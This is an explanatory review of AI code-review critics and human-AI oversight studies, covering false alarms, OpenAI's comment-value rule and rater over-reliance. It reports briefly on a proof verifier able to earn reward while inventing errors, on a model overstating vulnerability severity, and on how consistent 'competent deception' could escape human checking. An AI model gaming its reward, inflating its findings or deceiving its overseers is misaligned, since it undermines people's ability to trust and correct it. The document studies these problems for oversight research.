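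CriticGPT's training probably contributed to its invented bugs and nitpicks. Most of the programs it was trained on contained an inserted bug, so its training included few examples of code that deserved no criticism.

On ChatGPT's naturally occurring bugs, the three kinds of reviewer compared as follows:

| Who wrote the critique | Severe problems left out | Hallucinated bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
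| Person alone | Most | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Fewer | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About as few as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Evaluators using CriticGPT missed fewer problems than those working unaided, but their critiques included more false and trivial claims. McAleese and colleagues could not say which balance between the two was best for training, and they acknowledged that the rate of hallucinated bugs and nitpicks was "still quite high".

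### When is a comment worth showing?

OpenAI later adopted an explicit rule for a code reviewer that its own engineers use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the expected value of showing a comment as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is worth showing if the result is positive. In two examples with made-up numbers, a programmer spends 5 minutes checking each comment and loses another 10 if it is a false alarm.

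- **A likely, serious bug:** the comment has an 80% chance of being correct and would save 60 minutes. Its value is 0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 41 minutes gained.
- **A doubtful, trivial bug:** the comment has a 30% chance of being correct and would save 5 minutes. Its value is 0.3 × 5 − 5 − 0.7 × 10 = −10.5, or 10.5 minutes lost.

The rule can be rearranged to give the lowest probability at which a comment is worth showing:

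P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

For the serious bug, a comment breaks even if it has a 15/70, or about 21%, chance of being correct, so one that is wrong three times out of four would still be worth reading. For the trivial bug, the figure is 15/15, or 100%, so even a comment that is certain to be correct would only break even. A hallucinated bug is a bad comment because it is wrong, while a nitpick is bad even when correct, because acting on it saves less time than reading it takes. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

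The rule is hard to apply because the critic needs a realistic estimate of its chance of being right, and CriticGPT's invented claim about `Cryptodome` was worded as confidently as its correct comment about the tag. A false alarm also does more harm when it follows many others, because a programmer who has seen ten may stop reading the reviewer's comments altogether. For this reason, Trębacz and colleagues prioritized precision over recall and accepted that their reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs.

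### How often do current critics raise false alarms?

Recent estimates vary enormously, partly because the answer keys contain mistakes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reported that language models often reject correct programs, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models reviewed short programs and gave either a verdict alone or a verdict with an explanation and a proposed fix. They rejected these shares of the supposedly correct programs:

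| Models and answer key | Verdict alone | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, original key | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, original key | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, key checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, disputed programs also checked against the written requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The last two rows also include Java programs, while the first two cover only Python. Even so, correcting the answer key made a large difference. Of the programs that still counted as correct after the stronger tests, 135 had been rejected by at least one model asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag confirmed a defect in 77 of these and found none in 23, while most of the others were ambiguous. The final figures may be slightly too favourable to the models, because Farrag looked hardest for defects in the programs they had rejected.

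Some of the confirmed defects could also count as nitpicks. In 29 programs, the only defect appears at a numeric limit, for instance when a number is too large for the computer's usual format. If these programs count as correct, the false-alarm rates rise from 3.7% to 5.0% and from 5.9% to 8.7%.

Asking for an explanation and a fix produced more false alarms, but it also gave the user something to test. When the models rightly rejected a faulty program, their fix passed the tests in 93.1% of reviews. In terms of OpenAI's rule, an explanation makes a comment slightly less likely to be correct but easier to check. But applying a fix without checking it is risky. Of 121 fixes for correct programs, excluding programs that turned out to be defective, 35 failed the tests or did not run.

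Even when a critic has a low false-alarm rate, many of its alarms can be false if few programs are faulty. Suppose a critic catches nearly all faulty programs and wrongly rejects 5.9% of correct ones. If 10 of every 100 programs are faulty, it rejects about 5 of the 90 correct programs, so roughly two thirds of its rejections are right. If only one program in 100 is faulty, it rejects about 6 correct programs for every faulty one, so only about one rejection in seven is right. A critic tested on code full of inserted bugs will therefore look more precise than it is on ordinary code.

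In security work, models now seem to exaggerate real problems more often than they invent false ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview searched open-source software for vulnerabilities. Outside security firms assessed most of the findings in the sample below. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes how the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, assessed 45 vulnerabilities reported by another Anthropic service.

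| Findings assessed | Not real | Real, but less serious than claimed | Confirmed as claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,752 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 165 (9%) | 493 (28%) | 1,094 (62%) |
| 45 reported vulnerabilities in curl | 4 (9%) | 36 ordinary bugs (80%) | 5 vulnerabilities (11%) |

Some of the downgrades happened because the curl maintainers had recently raised their standard for calling a bug a vulnerability. They had also fixed many flaws that other AI tools had found, so fewer serious ones remained. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but far too long, and he thinks they label bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. One false finding came with a suggested patch that would have introduced the vulnerability the finding warned about.

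Exaggeration also occurred outside curl. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, and reported that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also doubts Anthropic's figures for how many findings are real, because Anthropic's public list has more findings withdrawn or marked as duplicates than fixed. But most findings on the list were still awaiting a fix, so this comparison is inconclusive.

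### Fewer comments and more context

The simplest remedy is to ask for fewer comments. The length setting in CriticGPT's search does this without retraining the model, and newer AI reviewers can follow written instructions instead. Trębacz and colleagues tried instructions ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Each team can then choose its own balance, but a reviewer that makes fewer comments usually also finds fewer real bugs.

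A person can delete the bad comments, as CriticGPT's raters did, but checking each comment takes some of the time a critic is supposed to save. A rater who knows nothing about PyCryptodome's naming may well keep the hallucinated bug and delete a useful comment.

Giving the critic more information can improve precision and recall together. CriticGPT was given only a user's request and a short piece of code. Many later reviewers were given only the changed lines of a larger program, so they could easily report a check as missing when another file already performs it. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could run code and read all of a project's files.

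The type of evidence matters. Farrag gave the models the results of running the examples in each program's written requirements. This changed the false-alarm rate, measured against the fully corrected answer key, by only 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The examples mostly cover ordinary inputs, but many of the disputes were about unusual ones, such as negative numbers or repeated values. A reviewer that can run code can choose an input to test a suspicion, which Farrag's models could not do.

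Running the proposed fix can also expose a false alarm. Farrag tested a filter, taken from the original study, that runs the program and the fix on the same inputs. If both always give the same output, or if the fix fails where the program works, the filter overturns the rejection. Measured against an answer key checked by stronger tests, the filter lowered the false-alarm rate on Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6%, but it also overturned 11 correct rejections.

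Developers can also train a critic to be more selective. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, to make fewer but more important comments. When people evaluated its reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects, they found its comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant than GPT-5's.

A selective critic can look better than it is if nobody measures what it misses. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested nine code reviewers on 174 past changes to Python projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. Language models judged 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The best reviewers found about a third. The usefulness score also counts valid style suggestions, so a reviewer can score well with comments that many programmers would call nitpicks.

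The same tests suggest that precision and recall don't always conflict. When Pereira and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own reviews, every model found more of the known bugs, and a larger share of its comments were useful.

### Checking the critic with a second model

A separate check can remove comments before anyone sees them. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a reviewer with a module that drops comments contradicted by the code change. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model, its precision was 33.9% and its recall was 20.0%. The same model in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had a higher recall, 28.9%, but a precision of only 7.23%. Claude Code made 4,580 comments on 200 proposed changes, about 23 per change. The two tools differ in other ways, so the module may not account for the whole difference. The precision figures may also be too low if the list of known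 problems was incomplete, as Farrag's answer key was.

Shao and colleagues built a similar check, which they call meta-verification, into the training of their proof verifier, which could otherwise earn full reward while inventing errors. The verifier scores each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and its original reward depended mainly on how close that score was to an expert's:

score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

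Mathematicians graded some of the verifier's reports, asking whether the problems existed and whether they justified the score. Shao and colleagues then trained a meta-verifier to give such grades and multiplied the verifier's reward by its grade:

reward = format reward × score reward × meta-verifier's grade

The format reward is 1 if the report follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score cannot make up for invented problems, and a report that the meta-verifier grades 0 gets a total reward of 0. The reports improved by the meta-verifier's own grades, while the scores stayed as accurate as before.

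The method relies on the same assumption as critiques for people, that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues found that this was true of their models. When labelling new proofs, they ran several meta-verifications on each report of a problem and accepted the report only if most of them confirmed it.

A majority vote among checkers helps most when they make different mistakes. If each of five checkers wrongly confirms an invented flaw 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will confirm it only about 6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 20%.

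*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that more than 80 AI agents, including ten assigned to review the finding, endorsed a nonexistent vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker learn about a secret key by sending altered messages and comparing the library's responses. The agents all wrongly assumed that a message with valid padding (the filler added before encryption) would yield the real key. In the attack, such a message would yield a wrong key, and the library would respond just as it does to invalid padding. Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL, ran three test cases, and found no difference between the responses.

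Agarwal then required a practical test wherever possible and told some agents to try to disprove each finding. Across seven projects, this process removed about 79% of roughly 171 candidate flaws, but it also removed at least one real flaw. The agents unanimously rejected a bug in the image-colour library lcms2 because they thought triggering it would take a file of at least 174 megabytes. An agent with different instructions later found a way to trigger it with 4.8 kilobytes. These results come from one person's work, without a comparison against simpler methods, but they show that agents can agree on a mistake, whether accepting a false flaw or rejecting a real one.

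Commercial AI code reviewers now use similar checks. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a team of agents looks for bugs, tries to verify them and ranks them by severity. Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true share of false alarms could be higher, because an engineer may ignore a bad comment without marking it.

### Critics for training and critics for people

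Trębacz and colleagues argue that over-sensitivity is acceptable in a critic used to train a model, because nobody has to read its comments. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a model earns 1 point when the critic accepts its program and 0 when the critic rejects it. If the critic rejects a share r of faulty programs and a share f of correct ones, a correct program earns 1 − f on average and a faulty one earns 1 − r, so a correct program earns r − f more.

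In a hypothetical example, a sensitive critic rejects 90% of faulty programs and 20% of correct ones, which gives correct code an advantage of 0.7. A cautious critic that rejects 50% and 2% gives an advantage of only 0.48. The sensitive critic therefore provides the stronger training signal, although it rejects ten times as many correct programs. It is less clearly better for a person reviewing 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, because it would raise 9 true alarms and 18 false ones, while the cautious critic would raise 5 true alarms and about 2 false ones.

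Missed flaws are also more dangerous in training, because the model can learn to repeat them. Consistent false alarms are harmful too, because the model learns to avoid whatever triggers them. Trębacz and colleagues warn that this could make the model's code overly cautious or stylised.

A critic used in training can also receive extra information about the task. A critic that reviews people's everyday work often lacks this information, so it has to guess what the programmer intended and can mistake a deliberate choice for a bug. OpenAI therefore treats reviewing code for people as a separate task in training.

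CriticGPT's raters fall between these two cases. They have to read and check every comment, so false alarms waste their time. But their ratings also train a model, so missed flaws do harm too.

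## When do people judge better with AI help, and when do they just defer to it?

A rater who checks every comment can reject a critic's false alarms instead of passing them on into the ratings. But even a rater who accepts every comment unchecked may score better than someone working without help. If an AI is right 75% of the time and a person alone is right 55% of the time, the person can gain 20 percentage points by copying the AI's answers. To show that people contribute their own judgement, an experiment has to compare assisted people with both unassisted people and the AI alone. People using CriticGPT wrote better reviews than unassisted people, but raters did not clearly prefer these reviews to the ones CriticGPT wrote by itself.

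Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. According to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), these teams tended to lose when making decisions and gain when creating something. They also gained when the person alone was better than the AI, and lost when the AI was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear gain or loss.

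A little arithmetic shows why a good AI is hard to improve on. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils:

assisted accuracy = a + (1 − a) × c − a × s

A person who reviews the AI's answers improves on its accuracy only if (1 − a) × c is larger than a × s, where a is the share of answers the AI gets right, c is the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and s is the share of its right answers that the person wrongly changes. If the AI is right 75% of the time, people have to correct more than 3% of its wrong answers for every 1% of its right answers that they wrongly change. If it is right 95% of the time, they have to correct more than 19%. Accepting the AI's judgement when it is wrong (over-reliance) lowers c, and rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance) raises s.

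People may need to find out when they were wrong before they can strike this balance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues. AI explanations were associated with better joint results in studies that told participants whether their answers were right, and with worse results in studies that did not. Other differences between the studies could explain this. But the pattern is worrying for raters, who often get no such feedback because nobody has the right answers.

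### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Google DeepMind found a way for people and an AI to check facts more accurately together than either did alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) had people and an AI fact-checker judge 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot. A typical sentence, from an answer about green lakes, would be that phosphorus and nitrogen "act as fertilizers for algae". Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

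The AI fact-checker, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits a sentence into separate claims and searches the web for each one. It then selects word-for-word quotations, explains what they imply about each claim, and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. They measured the AI's confidence by the share of runs that agreed with the majority.

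| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person without help | 75.1% |
| A majority of several people without help | 80.6% |
| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise a majority of people without help | 89.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise a majority of people who saw its search results and quotations | 91.3% |

An appendix to the paper puts the unassisted majority at 84.7% instead of 80.6%, which would still leave people behind the AI.

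The combination works because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. Jain and colleagues sent people the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. The AI judged only 60.5% of these correctly, while a majority of unassisted people judged 71.3% correctly. The difference is about 30 verdicts, or 1.6% of the full set, which accounts for the rise in accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The AI must have been right on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences, so people would have had few errors to correct and many chances to overturn a correct verdict.

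Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. The method also needs an AI whose confidence can be trusted, but CriticGPT described invented bugs as confidently as real ones.

### Quotations helped and verdicts misled

The researchers then asked what kind of help people should get with the doubtful sentences. It was not obvious that any help would work, since the AI was worse than people on exactly these cases. They ran ten experiments at about the same time, with an average of 72 people in each. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw different parts of the AI's output. These are some of the results for individual raters on the 280 sentences:

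| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's own accuracy. It means people who saw the reasoning and verdicts accepted many mistakes they would have caught without help. Across all the sentences, this loss cancelled most of what they gained when the AI was right, and the small overall improvement could have been due to chance.

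Only the combination of search results and quotations made people more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. Search results alone made no measurable difference, perhaps because people had to find the relevant passages themselves. Adding the AI's confidence to the full output did not prevent over-reliance, even though the AI had low confidence on all 280 sentences. People also over-relied on a verdict shown with only a confidence score. When they saw the verdict alone, the drop in their accuracy on the AI's mistakes was not statistically significant.

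One group saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they gained nothing from it, with an overall accuracy of 64.9%. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored it.

Quotations and verdicts probably had different effects because quotations leave the rater to draw the conclusion. A rater who sees a verdict can accept it without comparing it with the evidence, and the AI's reasoning, written to support the verdict, makes it easier to accept. The quotations may also have been sound in many cases where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. If so, a rater who read only the quotations could still judge the sentence correctly. The experiment did not test these explanations separately, and the researchers did not check how often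 the quotations were misleading.

Warnings and bonus pay did not stop raters from over-relying on the AI. Each display carried a warning that it could be misleading, and a tutorial told raters that the AI made mistakes and that they should use its information critically. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Every form of help made raters slower.

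### The benefit faded with practice

People from the same pool later returned for another round, with an average of 471 people per experiment. They had more fact-checking experience by then, and their unaided individual accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%.

The quotations no longer made a measurable difference. The full output, with verdicts and confidence, now reduced accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Dividing the work between people and the AI still improved accuracy, which reached 90.3% when the people had no help.

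Practice may also explain part of the 91.3% in the earlier table. Jain and colleagues opened that experiment to everyone who had taken part before, so that they could collect enough verdicts for a majority vote. They compared the result with verdicts from the first round, when raters were less experienced. Better evidence for quotations comes from comparing separate groups that worked at the same time. In that comparison, quotations raised individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%.

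Critiques that improve a beginner's ratings may do nothing for the same person a few months later, or may make the ratings worse. The AI will probably change over that time too, so developers who use a critic for years would need to keep comparing assisted raters with unassisted ones.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

In the fact-checking study, people could search the web and judge many sentences from general knowledge. Recchia and colleagues instead chose questions that most people have no way to answer. They asked 192 participants about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Each participant answered four two-choice questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5.

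The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. They gave each person three questions the model had answered correctly in advance and one it had got wrong, so its accuracy was exactly 75%. They also suggested ways to test the model, such as restarting the conversation to see whether it contradicted itself.

Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. The model's original answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by copying them.

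In the paper, participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model was wrong. Since they were right 71% of the time overall, they must have answered wrongly in about 18% of the cases where the model was right. In the formula, they gained 0.25 × 37.5 = 9.4 points and lost 0.75 × 18 = 13.5, which leaves them about 4 points below the model.

Some of the 72 successes had little to do with good judgement. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation after giving the wrong one beforehand. But in 40, participants caught the model in a contradiction, pieced together the answer from its replies, or did both. So people can learn something by questioning a model about a subject they do not know, but only as long as the model's mistakes make its answers inconsistent. They would have less to find if its false answers were consistent, whether through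 error or competent deception.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, which made them less willing to follow the model. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave to its original answer by about three, compared with about five for the other participants. They were more accurate when the model had been wrong, but not clearly more accurate overall (73% against 69%). The researchers had not planned the analysis that found the benefit when the model was wrong, so that result needs to be replicated.

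### Whose knowledge produced the earlier gains?

These results are less encouraging than those of an earlier experiment that inspired the work. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions by talking to an unreliable model. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others understanding of a long text. The people did better than both the model alone and people without it.

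Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest that, on the factual questions, people may have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages per factual question they got right and 5.6 per question they got wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful questioning had produced the gains, longer conversations might have led to better answers.

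Suppose a person using this strategy knows 30% of the answers and copies the rest from a model that is right 60% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. The person will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%, which is 12 points higher than the model, without evaluating any of its answers. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy gives 96.5%, a gain of only 1.5 points, because the better model already answers correctly most of the questions the person knows.

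The reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, even if every extra message helped. The pattern did not appear in the questions about long texts, where people also beat the model, perhaps by contributing a different skill, such as finding the right passage.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

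One weakness of the first study was that participants had only the model to check its claims against. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues let people use the internet and gave them far more time. They paid 106 freelancers $17.50 for each of 48 questions on the same kinds of subjects. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a new estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

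Half the participants also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not help, since people who had it answered 73% of questions correctly and people without it answered 74% correctly. Experts thought that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

The more troubling result is that participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing the research, even when the answer was wrong. The second wave of participants showed the same pattern, even though they received an extra $15 for every correct answer.

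Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements. One question offered two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and GPT-4 explained the sentence part by part. Someone who looks up the word for "funeral" and finds that GPT-4 translated it correctly may become more confident in GPT-4's choice, even if both translations use that word.

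Confirming that one statement in an answer is true should make little difference to a person's confidence in the answer. Suppose right answers contain only true statements, while 90% of the statements in wrong answers are true. A person who starts out 75% confident and confirms one statement should then be 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.9), or about 77%, confident. Checking a statement is useful when it would be false if the answer were wrong.

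Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. The questions were hard, and whatever misled GPT-4 could also have misled a non-expert reading about the subject online. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed a similar group to research the same questions without first seeing an answer.

Ten other people worked without any AI, although they were not assigned to this group at random. They got 73% right on average, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the other two groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that seeing GPT-4's answers pulled people's scores towards GPT-4's own score of 75%, which helped the weakest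 participants and held back the best.

### Programmers looked where the AI pointed

A different danger for code reviewers is that the AI's comments, even if all correct, may draw attention away from the bugs it missed. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for the influence of a first piece of information on later judgements. The 2022 experiment with summaries did not settle whether critiques have this effect.

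Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, looked for this effect in 72 reviews by 29 programmers. They planted 48 problems, ranging from repeated code to logic errors, in small Java and Python programs. Programmers started a third of the reviews from scratch, another third from a GPT-4 review whose comments they could keep, change or delete, and the rest from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this last review themselves and had ChatGPT reword it, but presented it as the work of an AI.

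Programmers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 had reported. Their reviews were longer and raised more issues, but most of the additional issues were minor. The median reviewer reported half of the planted problems, the same as without GPT-4. GPT-4's own reviews included 42% of the planted problems on average, so people added very little.

If programmers had searched as thoroughly as they did without help and added their findings to GPT-4's, they would have found about 71% of the problems. GPT-4 found 42%, and programmers working alone found about half, so they should have caught about half of the 58% that GPT-4 missed, or another 29%. This estimate is somewhat too high if people and GPT-4 tend to find the same easy problems, but the actual figure was so much lower that the programmers probably searched less thoroughly when they had help.

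Reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments also commented on fewer parts of the code. Their reviews covered 371 different lines in total, while reviews written from scratch covered 484. On one program that converts numbers between formats, three unassisted reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while three reviewers with GPT-4's comments raised three such issues. GPT-4 had overlooked a serious bug in this kind of program, the use of base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers, and a reviewer who stayed close to its comments could easily overlook it too.

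Programmers also kept almost everything in the complete review, so they reported nearly all the planted problems, which shows how much a critic with perfect recall and precision could help. But they could not know that this review was perfect, and they accepted GPT-4's incomplete one almost as readily. Neither kind of review saved time. Programmers took an average of 42 minutes without help, 56 with GPT-4's comments and 57 with the complete list, though the differences were not statistically significant. They were about equally confident in all three cases.

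The experiment had only 24 reviews of each kind, so it could have missed a moderate benefit, and later models find more bugs than GPT-4 did. When a critic catches more problems, people have fewer left to overlook, but they may also be less inclined to keep looking. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers said they often worried that over-reliance on AI would make reviews shallower.

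Comments from other people can also direct reviewers' attention, and sometimes this helps. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code with or without existing comments. The comments helped them find certain types of bug they would otherwise have missed. The difficulty is getting reviewers to follow up the critic's suggestions and still search the rest of the program.

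### One critique behind several ratings

When several raters read the same critique, it may influence all of them in the same way. A small trial of scientific peer review offers tentative evidence of this. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, took a paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected after its four reviewers rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8, on a scale where 5 is just below the standard for acceptance and 6 just above it. They had ChatGPT write a detailed critique without a rating and gave the critique to four other people, who rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

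The researchers suggest anchoring as one possible explanation for the similar ratings. The critique listed many strengths and weaknesses, which may have led everyone towards the middle of the scale. But four people could also give similar ratings by chance, and two of them never opened the paper, so they had only the critique to go on. The trial covered a single paper and is best read as a reason to run a larger trial.

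If RLHF raters agree more closely because they saw the same critique, their agreement may only reflect the kind of shared bias that McAleese and colleagues warned about, even though developers often treat closer agreement as a sign of reliable data.

### Is a critique a verdict or a piece of evidence?

A typical critique is more like the reasoning and verdicts that misled raters in the study by Jain and colleagues than like the other kinds of help the study tested. It states that something is wrong and gives reasons to believe it, and it doesn't usually just present facts for the rater to interpret.

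But some critiques are easier for a rater to test than others. CriticGPT's comment on the `/safedir` function gave a verdict and told the rater what to try. A critic could also leave out the verdict and show only that the function opens `/safedir_private/keys.txt`. The rater would then have to decide whether this matters, but could hardly be misled about whether it happens. ARBITER, a model that Deng and colleagues rewarded for producing inputs that break a program, supplies this kind of evidence.

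Many flaws cannot be demonstrated this way. A critique that a summary leaves out something important depends on an opinion about what is important, which quoting the missing passage does not settle. Saunders and colleagues tested quotations only alongside critiques, so their experiment does not show what raters would have done with quotations alone.

Another option is to show the critique later. Tufano and colleagues recommend that programmers finish their own review before they see the AI's, so that its comments don't narrow their search. This would not save time, but it could bring the total closer to the 71% estimated above. A quick guess beforehand is probably not enough. In both studies by Recchia and colleagues, participants recorded an initial estimate, and many still accepted the model's mistakes.

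Whatever the design, AI help can raise people's average accuracy while making them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. DeepMind's raters were slightly more accurate overall when they saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, but their accuracy on the cases it got wrong fell from 61.5% to about 45%. An evaluation of a critic should therefore report people's accuracy separately for cases where the critic is right, raises a false alarm or misses a flaw.

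## What happened when AI critics were put into everyday review work?

Once a critic is in everyday use, nobody has a complete list of the flaws it should have found, so companies mostly count what people do with its comments. OpenAI published such figures in December 2025 for the code reviewer in Codex, its programming agent. Maja Trębacz, one of the reviewer's developers, had also worked on CriticGPT.

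CriticGPT shaped the new reviewer's methods, but Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT suited simpler tasks and was not fit for deployment. It commented on one short answer to one request. A programmer at work usually submits a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to a program that may have thousands of files. A change that looks correct on its own can break something elsewhere in the program. The new reviewer can open any file in the project, run code and reason at length before it comments. OpenAI trained it to prioritize precision over recall.

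By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every pull request inside the company. Trębacz and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pull requests written entirely by Codex that received comments | 36% |
| Comments on those pull requests that led the author to change the code | 46% |
| Comments on human-written pull requests that led the author to change the code | 53% |
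| Reactions to comments that were positive | Over 80% |

### What does a changed line of code prove?

A code change made after a comment shows that the author thought the comment worth acting on, but not that the bug was real or that the change fixed it. Authors often made these changes with help from Codex, and accepting a suggestion can take less effort than checking whether it is right. Acting on a nitpick also counts as much as acting on a security flaw.

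Some of the comments that authors ignored were probably correct. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz said that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found out only after an hour of digging that it was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the comments also struggled, because they did not maintain the code. Checking a reported flaw may still be easier than finding one, but it can be slow even for the person who wrote the code.

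The 80% figure covers only comments that got a reaction, and Trębacz and colleagues don't say what share of all comments those were. They take the similar rates of code changes, 46% and 53%, as a sign that the reviewer works about as well on code from Codex, the same underlying model, as on code from people. But people may give Codex different kinds of work, or care less about code they didn't write. Neither rate accounts for bugs the reviewer missed.

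To measure missed bugs, the researchers collected problems that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. They then varied how much computation GPT-5.1-Codex could use to look for them. It found a large share of the serious problems with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. As the computation was reduced, its recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. Reviews that use little computation are therefore less dependable on model-written code, which is being produced in ever larger amounts.

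This test probably overstates recall, because a bug that AI reviewers tend to miss had little chance of entering the collection. It also cannot show whether a longer review finds new bugs, since somebody would have to check each new report. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer pull requests now need a bug fix after programmers merge them into the main program. That is closer to what a company wants to know, but they give no numbers, and the models that write the code were improving over the same period.

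### Other code reviewers

OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes a test at Datadog, a company that monitors other companies' software. Datadog reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and had Codex review them. The engineers who had dealt with those incidents thought Codex's comments would have made a difference in more than ten cases, about 22% of the total.

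Human reviewers had approved all of these changes, so Codex flagged dangers they had missed. But the engineers knew what had gone wrong, and a relevant warning is easier to recognise in hindsight than among a day's other comments. Datadog's test also covered only harmful changes, so it doesn't measure how many comments on harmless code programmers would have to read for each incident prevented. OpenAI published the result as a customer story, which is another reason for caution.

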